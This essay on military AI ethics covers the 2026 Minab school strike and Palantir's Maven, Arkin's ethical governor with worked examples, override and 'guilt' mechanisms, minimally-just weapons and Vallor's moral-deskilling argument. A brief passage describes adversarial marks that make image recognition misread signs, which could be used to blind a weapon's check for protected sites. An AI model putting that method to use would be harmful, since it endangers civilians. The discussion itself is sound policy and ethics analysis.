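# Ethics in the machine or character in the operator: the debate over military AI systems

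## Military AI systems, their operators and the law they must follow

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, recommend attacks and, in some weapons, carry them out. Many people who agree that such systems need ethical limits disagree about whether to build those limits into the machine or rely on the operator's character and judgment. An operator here is anyone who deploys, directs or supervises a military AI system, including the commander who decides to use it. The debate now includes a strike in Iran in February 2026.

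### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media reported a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

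The main American targeting database listed the site, which had once been part of a military compound, as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays a Bloomberg News investigation, explains how the entry became outdated. By about 2017 walls and entrances separated the school from the compound. Satellite images from the following year showed brightly painted buildings and a football field. In 2019 an American analyst noted changes at the site, but the note went into a system separate from the targeting database.

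News reports give two accounts of what went wrong in the 2026 US strike on a school in Minab, Iran. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, by CNN's Zachary Cohen, cites sources who said that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, for "expediency". Bloomberg's sources stressed instead that some staff at US Central Command, which conducted the strike, relied too heavily on Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, and expected it to catch old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that no member of the Pentagon's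 civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* notes that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Nearly all of this comes from unnamed officials, and by mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had not released its own report.

Both accounts could be true, but they suggest different repairs. If the software had blocked any target with intelligence past a certain age until somebody checked a recent image, the school might have come off the list however rushed the commanders were, though they could presumably have ordered the block removed. The same faulty database might also have done no harm if the commanders had stopped because of the warnings. The question is whether the ethical safeguard should be in the software or in the person.

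### Kinds of system, kinds of operator

The answer depends partly on how much the machine does. A person steers a remotely piloted drone from a distance and decides what it attacks. Ukraine relies largely on such drones in its war against Russia. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief puts the price of a one-way attack drone as low as $400, and cites Ukrainian officials who credited drones with more than 80 per cent of the enemy targets destroyed by the end of 2025. Software may steer the drone through jamming or guide its last seconds of flight, but the pilot has already picked the target.

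A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides. Maven is the leading American example, and *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how a strike moves through it. Central Command's version drew on 179 data feeds in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite or drone video with a yellow box, and analysts review the labels. A user then selects a target, and the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, ranking them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that Maven can also generate whole lists of targets by category and rank them by strategic importance.

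American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. CSIS also says the software can speed up targeting without losing analytical rigour. At least as a general claim, that is hard to reconcile with what officials have said about Minab. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has insisted that people always make the final decision to engage a target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

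An autonomous weapon system does not need a person to decide on each attack. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, quotes the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which defines it as a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Ukraine's Octopus interceptor fits this definition because it detects incoming Russian drones and destroys them in mid-air without anyone having to approve each interception. The definition depends on what the weapon can do after activation, so it includes weapons that a person watches and can override. It excludes Maven, even when a hurried officer gives its recommendations little thought. A system can therefore influence many decisions to kill without counting as an autonomous weapon, the most contested category.

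A system usually has several operators. A senior commander decides whether to deploy it, perhaps with only a general understanding of what it does. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) contrasts this commander with a unit leader, who can ask which members of the team know the system best. Somebody also sets the area, hours and types of target to which the system is limited. With Maven, analysts then check the labels and an officer orders the strike. With a piloted drone, the pilot does most of this alone. Once Octopus is active, the only operator left may be a supervisor with a veto. Any of these people may later suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress over something they did or failed to prevent and believe was deeply wrong.

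The word "operator" leaves out some people whose work affected what Maven's operators could know, such as Palantir's engineers and the analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019.

Military writers sort these arrangements by the person's place in a "loop", the cycle from observing a target to acting against it. A person is in the loop when each attack needs their approval, on the loop when they can intervene only to stop an attack, and out of the loop when they have no part in the attack after activation. Maven's users are in the loop, a supervisor of Octopus is on it, and the operator of an autonomous weapon that has flown beyond radio contact is out of it. Alexander uses a stricter definition, in which an operator is "in the loop" only if they decide what the system does at every stage, from finding the target onwards. By that definition, an officer who approves items from a machine-made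 list is not clearly in the loop.

The labels also do not indicate how much the person's presence is worth. Wood and Rebera observe that someone in or on the loop may understand the system poorly or be physically too slow to intervene, as any human would be in high-frequency share trading. Critics who want more than a place in the loop ask for meaningful human control, which requires that the people involved have enough knowledge, time and power to make an attack a human decision.

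### The law of attack

The same law governs the use of every military AI system. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out the main duties. The United States has never ratified it but accepts the three duties most relevant here as binding on its forces.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A school that no armed force is using is not a military objective. In case of doubt, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that a school is civilian, but this presumption is of little use if the officer's database does not show that the building is a school.

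The rule of proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. It applies when the target is lawful and civilians are nearby. If planners had aimed at the Guard Corps base beside the school, knowing the school was there, they would have had to weigh the children's lives against the value of the base. There is no common unit for comparing the two. Whether an attack is lawful depends on what the attacker could reasonably have expected beforehand, so a terrible outcome does not by itself prove a breach.

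The planners at Minab seem never to have reached that question. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that the school was itself the object of a precision strike, so its destruction cannot count as incidental damage from an attack on the base. The failure was in the earlier duty to take precautions, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

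According to the Asser Institute's analysis, the strike was also a war crime only if the attacker wilfully aimed at civilians or civilian objects, or attacked indiscriminately. A UN-backed fact-finding mission has since found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the crime by attacking indiscriminately. The White House dismissed the UN body behind the mission, and no court has ruled on the question.

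These duties bind people. The person who decides on an attack by a piloted drone can see the target, but the commander who activates an autonomous weapon may have to do the verifying and weighing before anyone knows which particular objects it will strike.

Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its members may use force. They may be stricter than the law but may not permit what it forbids. A military could, for instance, require a general's approval for any strike within a set distance of a school. Some of these rules are easy to put into software. Octopus fires within limits that people set in advance, and in a weapon like this a rule of engagement can be entered as a setting. An instruction to use the least force the situation allows is harder to program.

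### Why users cannot see inside many of these systems

In older software, programmers wrote the rules, and other programmers could read them. To build a program that recognises missile launchers with machine learning, engineers instead show it many examples, and the program adjusts its internal numerical settings, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples. The result may work well and still be opaque, meaning that the user cannot see how it gets from inputs to outputs.

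Wood and Rebera distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when people could understand it but its actual users cannot, either because they lack the training or because the model has too many weights and connections for anyone to work through. Frequent retraining makes this worse, since a new version may replace a model before reviewers have finished examining it. A system is opaque in principle when nobody, including its developers, is in a position to understand it. They think virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Research might shrink the second category, since it includes cases where the relevant mathematics is not yet known.

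Their example shows why this matters more as the machine does more. An opaque recognition system flags an unarmed man as a threat, for reasons its users could not have predicted. If the system only advises, a guard looks at the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. If the same software is part of an autonomous weapon, no guard checks the video. The operators also cannot easily set limits to prevent the error, because they may not know that the system is prone to it.

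On the evidence so far, Minab was a different kind of failure. The fatal database entry was easy to understand but wrong, and the people who relied on it did not check it.

### Machine ethics, virtue ethics and the positions

Machine ethics aims to make a machine's own behaviour conform to ethical or legal norms. It is narrower than the ethics of technology, which covers how people should build and use machines. Engineers can encode the norms as explicit constraints. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, for example, proposed an ethical governor, software that blocks a robot's lethal action unless the constraints permit it. Engineers can also train a system on examples of acceptable and unacceptable conduct, or combine the two methods. The machine has to avoid firing on a school, but it does not have to understand why. After Minab, Palantir gave Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind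 a target and flag anything that might disqualify it. This is a modest step towards machine ethics, because a person still has to act on the flag.

Virtue ethics starts from what a person of good character would see, feel and do, whereas other theories start from rules or consequences. A virtue is a stable disposition to perceive, feel and act well. Wood and Rebera list courage, loyalty, discipline, restraint and mercy among the military virtues. Aristotle, from whom most of this tradition descends, held that people acquire virtues by habituation, becoming brave by repeatedly doing brave things, as musicians learn by playing. Practice also shapes their feelings, until they take pleasure in acting well and feel shame at acting badly. A soldier who spares a prisoner only because an officer is watching has obeyed a rule but does not yet have the virtue.

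A soldier cannot tell from dispositions alone where courage ends and recklessness begins, or what to do when loyalty conflicts with honesty. Aristotle therefore added practical wisdom, the capacity to see what a particular situation calls for when no rule settles it. Wood and Rebera illustrate it with the "naked soldier", an enemy combatant whom a rifleman catches bathing or enjoying the sun. The combatant is a lawful target, and a targeting system might classify him correctly, but a person might hesitate, having noticed something that the classification leaves out. Wood and Rebera take no side on whether killing him would be wrong. Virtue ethicists also disagree about how fully such perception can be put into words. Some think that each virtue yields rules a person can follow, while others think that no formula can capture the wise person's judgment.

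Supporters of machine ethics think a military system should itself block or refuse attacks that break the norms encoded in it. Supporters of operator character would rely mainly on operators' virtue and practical wisdom, and they worry about moral deskilling, in which people lose moral skill because they stop practising the judgments it depends on. Others would divide the protections among system design, operator training and the institutions that decide who may use a system and for what. Advocates of legal limits would ban machines from making certain decisions, however good the software or the operator.

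## The case for building ethical constraints into the machine

Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known case for machine ethics in weapons. In the late 2000s, with US Army funding, he and his colleagues designed the ethical governor and ran a prototype in simulation. Their published design is detailed enough to check against their aims. It mostly meets them, with one important exception in how it chooses a weapon.

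### Why a robot might behave better than a soldier

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin assumes that wars will continue and that armies will fight them with autonomous robots. He asks whether those robots could follow the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. He does not think this is a high standard, partly because about a tenth of the American troops in one survey from Iraq admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property.

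His most persuasive reason concerns self-preservation. A soldier at a checkpoint may be unable to tell whether an approaching car carries a family or a bomb. If he waits to find out, he may die, and few people would blame him for shooting. A robot alone at the checkpoint can wait, because the worst outcome for the army is the loss of a machine. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, conclude that an ethical robot must put civilian lives above its own survival, and that nobody could then excuse a civilian's death as the robot's self-defence. They admit that nothing guarantees its builders will design it that way. The advantage also shrinks when soldiers are nearby, since the robot may still use force to protect them.

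Robots also need not feel anger, fear or the wish to avenge a friend. They need not be prone to scenario fulfilment, the tendency of people under stress to bend new information to fit what they already expect. Arkin says this may have contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He expects robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information from more sources before firing. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their violations, and he thinks its presence alone might prevent some.

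Arkin claims that robots "can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of performing", though he does not expect them to be perfect and hopes that nobody will ever need them. If a robot kills fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaces, critics cannot refute this argument just by pointing to the civilians it does kill. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that the case for a ban has to outweigh strong moral reasons in favour of the technology.

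Still, most of Arkin's reasons describe human failings that a robot could lack, and they don't show that the robot's own failings will be fewer. A robot will not panic, but it might mistake a shovel for a rifle in certain light, and every robot running the same software would make the same mistake. People also might not accept "better than a soldier" as the standard. Okamoto points out in *Clockwork Courage* (2023) that people often tolerate an action from a human that they would find unacceptable from a robot.

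The argument also has little bearing on armies that kill civilians on purpose. Arkin's list of reasons civilians die in war includes genocide, punishment and looting. A robot has no such motives, but a commander who has them could order robots built without an ethical governor. The argument is strongest for armies that want to obey the law but sometimes fail to.

### How the governor reaches a decision

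The ethical governor takes its name from James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it as largely a "bolt-on component" between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. They thought a similar component could work in other robots, including those in health care. The military version does nothing until somebody has authorised lethal force, a military need exists and a person has accepted responsibility.

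1. The robot's control software proposes an attack. In the demonstrations it proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have something to stop.
2. The robot's recognition software labels the target, for example as a combatant, and attaches a certainty, λ. The governor compares λ with a threshold, τ, that somebody has set for the mission. If λ is lower, the robot may not fire, though it may move to get a better look.
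3. The governor turns the available data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is close to a medical facility". It works these out afresh every time the robot proposes an attack.
4. It checks the statements against a list of prohibitions, taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. All of the prohibitions must be false. If even one is true, the attack is off.
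5. It checks a list of obligations, which come from the rules of engagement for the mission, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. At least one must be true.
6. It searches for a weapon and a release position that would cause an acceptable amount of harm.
7. If every check succeeds, the attack goes ahead. Otherwise the governor suppresses it and tells the robot's planning software and the operator which constraint was responsible. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.

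Put in one line, the rule is:

permit = (λ ≥ τ) AND (no prohibition is true) AND (at least one obligation is true) AND (harm is acceptable)

The law of war mainly limits whom soldiers may attack and leaves them free to spare a lawful target. Arkin and colleagues unusually added obligations, so that a robot would attack only when its orders required it to and a person could always trace the attack to an order. Such a robot would be more cautious than the law requires when its orders were narrow. But if its orders covered the "naked soldier", the enemy whom a rifleman catches bathing, nothing in this design would lead it to spare him, and supporters of operator character will object to that.

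Each constraint is a short record that a person can read. This is the one for cultural property, slightly shortened:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | No attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Active | Yes |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

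The type, the "active" switch and the logical form affect what the robot does. The type matters because the governor requires every prohibition to be false but at least one obligation to be true. The origin and the descriptions let the governor explain a refusal to people. The full description protects the building itself, while the logical form blocks any attack near it. The encoded rule is stricter than the law, which does not make every target near a museum immune. Somebody also has to decide what distance counts as near and which places count as landmarks.

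### Three encounters with the same trucks

In an example with invented numbers, a drone patrols an area where its orders require it to attack enemy convoys. It carries a large bomb and a small missile, and the certainty threshold for identifying military trucks is 0.95.

The drone finds four trucks, and its recognition software labels them as military with a certainty of 0.92. This is below the required 0.95, so the governor blocks the attack, and the drone flies lower for a better look.

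The certainty rises to 0.97, but the trucks have now parked beside a museum. Both conditions of the cultural-property rule now hold, so the governor blocks the attack again and tells the operator why. The value of the trucks makes no difference, because the governor applies prohibitions before it weighs harms and benefits.

An hour later the trucks are on an open road. The certainty is still 0.97, no prohibition applies, and the order to attack convoys is in force. The governor evaluates the bomb, which has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the trucks. From the best release position it would probably kill one person in a roadside house. The mission's settings allow that much harm, so the drone drops the bomb.

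The governor never evaluated the missile, which would have had an 80 per cent chance of success and harmed nobody in the house.

### The weapon the search never tries

The published routine produces this outcome. The governor starts with the most effective weapon and considers every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards positions that violate a prohibition, estimates the "carnage" at each of the others from casualties and damage to buildings, and selects the position with the lowest figure. It then checks whether that much damage is acceptable given the target's importance. Importance ran from 1 to 5, and the prototype accepted no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. If the damage is acceptable, the search ends. The governor tries a less effective weapon only if the first has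 no acceptable release position.

The routine therefore minimises harm for each weapon it tries, but not across all the weapons on board. This falls short of the duty of precaution in Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians. A proportionate attack can still breach this duty if another weapon would have achieved the same aim with less harm. The routine also falls short of its designers' own standard. Arkin and colleagues say they follow the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires an attacker to reduce civilian casualties as far as possible rather than merely tolerate them.

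In one demonstration, a simulated drone found an enemy convoy near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a place to drop a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The drone also carried four Hellfire missiles. In the prototype's hypothetical figures, a Hellfire endangered civilians within 20 feet and the bomb within 2,000 feet. Once the bomb had passed, nothing in the routine required it to test the missiles.

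The bomb might still have been the right choice. It had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the convoy, against 20 per cent for one Hellfire. Four Hellfires would have had about a 59 per cent chance, if each shot was independent, and a commander could reasonably argue that this was too low. But a person or the software should have made that comparison, and neither did.

The flaw looks easy to fix. The governor could test every weapon, discard those too unlikely to work, and choose the least harmful of the rest, though people would still have to decide how unlikely is too unlikely. The flaw arguably supports Arkin's general approach, because anyone can find it by reading a page of instructions, whereas a neural network's learned preference for big bombs might go unnoticed for years.

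### What the simulations could show

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, a program for simulating robot missions. Besides the convoy, they simulated an enemy gathering at a funeral, based loosely on a 2006 incident in which the American military declined to bomb a group of Taliban in a cemetery. The simulated drone proposed an attack, but the governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and stopped the attack.

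These tests show that the rules produce the intended answers when the robot has the right facts, but not that a robot would get the facts right. Arkin and colleagues assume accurate target discrimination, meaning the robot can tell combatants from civilians and estimate how certain it is. They acknowledge that this was beyond the technology of the time in most situations. The tests also did not compare the governor with soldiers facing the same choices, so Arkin's central claim remained a hypothesis. He said it was too early to tell whether the venture would succeed, and his list of unsolved problems included turning treaties into a form machines can use.

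The assumption about certainty matters as much as the one about recognition. With a threshold of 0.95, about one in twenty targets that only just reach it will be misidentified, even if the software's certainties are accurate. If the software is overconfident, the error rate could be much higher. Recognition software today usually depends on machine learning, so the governor's readable rules may depend on a certainty value that nobody can fully explain.

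Defenders reply that critics ask for too much at once. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects that critics treat reliability as one simple measure. The philosopher Don Howard, in Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, points out that the difficulty depends on the job. Britain's Brimstone missile, in its autonomous mode, must tell tanks from passenger vehicles within a set area. A robot sentry at a checkpoint would need to make far finer distinctions. This seems right, and suggests that armies should approve such weapons for particular tasks. But this would not help much with the tasks where soldiers commit most of the abuses in Arkin's survey, since those usually happen among civilians.

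Howard also claims that a drone with Arkin's governor would not have fired on the Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which American forces attacked in 2015. He says a human could have overridden the refusal, but only after a warning about a possible war crime. His claim is plausible only if somebody had loaded the hospital's coordinates into the drone or the drone had recognised a protective emblem on the building.

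### Responsibility, overrides and "guilt"

Even a good governor will sometimes allow an attack it should have stopped. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that using fully autonomous robots is therefore unethical, because somebody must be responsible for a possible war crime and it would be unjust to blame the commander. Others call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine's behaviour caused it.

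Arkin and colleagues answered with another piece of software, the responsibility advisor. Before a mission, the operator enters their name, military ID number and the date of their last training. The operator then chooses an approved mission and reads its obligations one at a time, with relevant cases from the news. They tick a box for each obligation, and do the same for any prohibitions that have changed since their training. Finally, they type their name to accept responsibility.

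This would make it much easier to find out who sent the robot and what they had agreed to. It probably does not answer Sparrow's worry about fairness, because a signature does not help an operator foresee a mistake that the robot's designers also failed to foresee. Arkin and colleagues' design offers a better reply. It keeps machine learning out of the ethical components and allows no changes to the rules during a mission, so an operator can at least know what the rules are. In a small test of the advisor, one of the experimenters played an inexperienced user and confirmed that the right warnings appeared in two scenarios. They left it to later experiments to test whether the warnings change what operators do.

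The design also lets people overrule the governor. One operator can stop an attack immediately, without giving a reason, but two authorised people must agree to force an attack that the governor has blocked, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The software shows them each constraint they are about to violate, and they must acknowledge every one. It then reports the override to higher authorities and to military and international lawyers. From that point the robot counts as an extension of the people who gave the order, and they are responsible for what it does.

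Arkin's group included the override because Walzer allows leaders to break the laws of war when catastrophe is imminent. They did not much like it, and suggested that it might be wiser to leave it out, so that the robot could only err towards not firing. It would at least help counter the haste that CNN's sources described before the Minab strike. Commanders could still ignore a warning, but two of them would have to put their names to the decision, and lawyers would hear about it at once.

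The last component, the ethical adaptor, deals with harm after it happens. It keeps a running total that the designers call "guilt", although they stress that the robot feels nothing. After each attack, the robot estimates the damage and compares it with its forecast. The total can only go up during a mission. As it rises, the adaptor disables the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, it disables them all until people review the mission or override the adaptor.

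In one simulation a drone bombed an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians. The bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building. With a maximum of 100, the adaptor calculated:

guilt = 0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

The 2 is the number of dead civilians, each with a weight of 1. The 50 is for civilian casualties beyond what the mission allowed, and the 25 is for excess damage to buildings. The factor of 0.75 reflects a mission of medium importance. For an important mission it would be 0.5, so the same harm would produce less guilt. The total was enough to disable the bombs. The drone then attacked another target with Hellfires, killed more civilians than it had predicted, and lost the use of all its weapons.

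The two deaths contributed only 1.5 points, and nearly all the rest came from the robot's failure to predict the harm. With these weights, 133 civilian deaths that the robot had predicted and the mission allowed would not bring the total to 100. A single friendly casualty would, because its weight is infinite. The designers chose the weights arbitrarily to show that the mechanism works, and an army could choose better ones. But as it stands, the adaptor mainly penalizes harm that the robot failed to predict. It also makes up for the weakness in the choice of weapons rather late, since the robot switches to the smaller weapon only after the bigger one has killed people whose deaths it had not predicted.

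### Weapons that only refuse

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, think Arkin's project is too ambitious. They call the governor "maximally-just" because it is meant to work out everything that is ethically permissible, including proportionality. They expect such complicated reasoning to go wrong, especially when interests conflict. They propose a "minimally-just" weapon instead. A person chooses the target in the usual way, and the weapon calls off the attack if it detects something clearly protected, such as a red cross, a listed site or a sign of surrender. The constraints are few and fixed, and the weapon never proposes an attack.

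If a minimally-just missile fails to detect a red cross, it hits the hospital, as an ordinary missile would have done. If it detects a red cross that is not there, it misses a lawful target. People may die if that target goes on to kill, but the mistake does not usually harm a civilian immediately. A fully autonomous robot with a governor can make a worse mistake, because it can attack somebody whom no person had chosen. This makes the minimal version much easier to defend, and Galliott and Scholz think that armies could build it with existing technology.

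An obvious objection is that enemies will paint red crosses on their tanks. Galliott and Scholz answer that this is already illegal, that the Red Cross could help to identify false markings, and that the weapon reacts only to protected objects that the attack's planners did not expect. If planners have seen the marking and concluded that it is false, they can account for it beforehand.

A more technical worry is that somebody might use small marks to stop a missile from recognising a red cross. Researchers have shown that such marks on a stop sign, which look like ordinary wear to a person, can make image-recognition software read it as a speed limit sign. Galliott and Scholz cite later experiments in which software that first locates the sign in the whole image recognised it every time. They conclude that fooling a weapon from every angle and distance would be difficult, but admit that the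 question needs more research. They would publish the software and data so that others could test them, which would presumably help attackers as well.

The school in Minab would have been harder for a missile to recognise than a hospital with a red cross on its roof. It had no such emblem, so the missile would have had to identify it from its painted walls and football field. Galliott and Scholz also suggest programming the locations of schools into weapons. This could have worked if the locations had come from a source other than the database that recorded the school as a military facility.

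The other danger is that people relax, as some staff at Central Command reportedly did with Maven. If officers assume a target is acceptable because the missile has not rejected it, they may check targets less carefully, and the minimal safeguard could leave civilians worse off. Nobody can rule this out by looking at the software alone. Telling operators plainly how little the weapon checks seems a better response to this risk than leaving the check out.

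### Machines that learn moral habits

Howard has the opposite complaint about Arkin. He accepts that a robot could outperform soldiers, but he thinks nobody can write a rule for every situation on a battlefield. He and the philosopher Ioan Muntean want to supplement Arkin's rules with a system that uses neural networks to learn moral habits from experience, much as a child does.

Virtue ethics can also be applied to the machine, so that the machine itself acquires the virtue. *The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) explains why this approach appeals to engineers. Aristotle thought that young people lack practical wisdom because they lack experience of particular situations, and machine learning also improves through experience. The paper focuses on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. The moral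 rewards could come from other people's reactions, from the machine's review of its own past actions, or from watching people who behave well. Because morality would then be a property of the whole system, Berberich and Diepold doubt that anyone could simply attach an ethics module, and so they disagree with Arkin, whose governor is an add-on of this kind.

Several research programmes have explored how to build virtue into machines. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) identifies five themes in this work, including imitation of exemplary agents and the use of neural networks as a model of moral thinking. Progress has been limited. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) calls virtue ethics "relatively elusive" for computer scientists, partly because it depends on human qualities such as emotion and flourishing. A child learns by making small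 mistakes and seeing how people react, but a weapon's mistakes can kill people, so most of its moral education would have to take place in simulation.

Arkin objects to learning systems of this kind because they are black boxes. The robot could not reconstruct the reasons for its choice, and the operator could not reliably predict what it would do. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and that when asked to justify a moral choice, they mostly make up reasons after the fact. He sees no grounds for demanding more of robots, and notes that researchers are making progress on software that explains a network's decisions.

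He has a point about explanations, but the reply is weaker on prediction. An officer who sends out a patrol cannot predict exactly what each soldier will do, but soldiers differ, and one may stop another. A thousand drones with the same network may all make the same mistake at the same time. The commander also has to judge before activating them whether they will comply with the law, and an explanation produced after the attack cannot inform that decision. Extensive testing in realistic conditions would help, and Howard himself recommends it for all autonomous weapons. A machine that stopped learning before deployment would be easier to test than one that went on learning in the field.

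Tonkens (2012) objects in *Out of Character* that virtue ethics itself forbids people to create virtuous machines. If so, engineers who accept the theory should not build a robot designed to follow it. Okamoto illustrates the problem with a robot soldier. If the robot really has the courage and judgment that would make it virtuous, it would seem to have a life of its own to live well, yet the army made it to fight and will never let it resign. That looks very much like slavery, and a virtuous engineer would have no part in it. If the robot is only a tool, the worry about slavery disappears, but then it is hard to see how the robot could have virtues, since Aristotelians hold that virtues help their possessor to flourish and a tool cannot do so.

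Okamoto tries to avoid this problem with what he and others call "virtual virtues". Like human virtues, they are general dispositions that make their possessor good at its function, but their purpose is the well-being of the people whom the robot's actions affect. A robot with virtual virtues does not need a happy life, so its makers do not wrong it by giving it a job it cannot leave. Tonkens allows that virtue ethics may help engineers make machines sensitive to moral considerations, and says that his worries may not apply to machines that only give advice.

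Okamoto's answer works, but it avoids slavery by giving the robot no good of its own, and it is doubtful whether "courage" is still the right word for a machine that has nothing to lose. Howard does not need the word, because his case for learning machines depends on whether they would spare the right people in situations that nobody wrote a rule for. So far he has offered a research programme, but no weapon that does this.

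## The case for cultivating character in operators

In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), the philosopher Shannon Vallor grants, for the sake of argument, Arkin's hope that robots will one day judge when to kill with fewer errors than the best-trained soldiers. She argues that an army that left these judgments to robots would still lose something it needs.

### What soldiers would stop practising

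Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. People acquire virtues by practice, at first by copying somebody who already has them.
2. Virtue requires moral skill, although skill alone is not enough. A soldier without the skill will go wrong even with the best intentions.
3. Soldiers acquire the skill of using force rightly by deciding whom to attack, when, and with how much force.
4. If machines make those decisions, soldiers lose the practice and, in time, the skill and the virtue that depends on it.
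5. Nobody is qualified to overrule a decision without having learned to make decisions of the same or a similar kind.
6. An army that automates these decisions will therefore end up with supervisors who cannot judge the machines they supervise.

This is a problem for any army that relies on a person "on the loop" to stop bad attacks. Vallor's example is a supervisor who approves or rejects counterattacks proposed by software that defends a government network. Even if the software works well, it is hard to see where the supervisor would have learned what a proportionate counterattack looks like. According to most theories, people become experts by doing a task repeatedly, seeing what happens, and being corrected by an expert. The first supervisors may have learned this in earlier jobs, but their successors will not have had those jobs.

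The same thing can happen without robots. Vallor describes an algorithm, developed at West Point, that ranks the members of a terrorist network by their value as targets and tends to rank mid-level lieutenants above senior commanders. She asks what officers would have left to judge if they also relied on software to decide whether to kill or capture each person and to pick the weapon (Maven already proposes one). They might only have to make sure that the instructions reached the right people intact.

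Vallor thinks losing moral skill would matter even if the machines never needed correcting. People regret the decline of handicrafts even when a factory makes equally good chairs, because they value the human ability to make them. She thinks moral skill is far more valuable than handicraft. Ideals such as courage, honour and compassion also help separate soldiers from mercenaries and criminals. They give enemies a reason to show each other some restraint, and they help a society take its soldiers back after a war.

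The comparison with handicrafts is awkward because a person who wants a handmade chair pays the extra cost himself. If robots really killed fewer civilians, keeping soldiers in practice would mean the deaths of civilians whom a robot would have spared. Vallor accepts that fewer civilian deaths must count in any assessment, though not as the whole of it, but she doesn't explain how to weigh lives against virtue. Her argument about supervisors is stronger because it doesn't require that trade. If no skilled people are left, nobody will notice when the machine is wrong, and that will harm civilians too.

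### Is war a good teacher?

Vallor argues that virtue is largely the ability to see the right course quickly, without working through principles. This is her reply to the objection that soldiers may have little moral practice to lose, since they rarely have time for moral reflection in combat. She also thinks keeping an ordinary military operation from descending into chaos takes a great deal of moral knowledge. Not every officer has this knowledge, but somebody in the chain of command must, because rules of engagement are no use without a person who can apply them well.

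A more serious problem is that practice does not always teach the right lesson. Vallor herself says that people need good examples and correction to learn from it. A rifleman may see what his shot did, but an officer who approves an air strike from a list may never find out who was in the building. If nobody tells him about his mistakes, he may repeat them more quickly with practice. Her argument therefore depends on armies already giving their people good practice, and she does not show that they do.

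She doubts that training could replace making real decisions. An army might try to shift the moral skill to the engineers who program its systems, but they would not acquire it by reading ethics textbooks and legal briefs. Wargames and virtual-reality simulators might do better, though she thinks it "highly questionable" that they would have enough of the detail and gravity of real decisions. She is probably right about the gravity, but a simulator can show trainees exactly who was in the house after every strike, which operators in war often don't learn.

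Vallor thinks the risk of deskilling depends on the workplace. She notes that computers took over filing and copying and left many office workers with more demanding jobs. She also admits that armies can deskill people without automation, by giving them legalistic templates and decision trees. Arkin's responsibility advisor, with its boxes to tick, might be an example.

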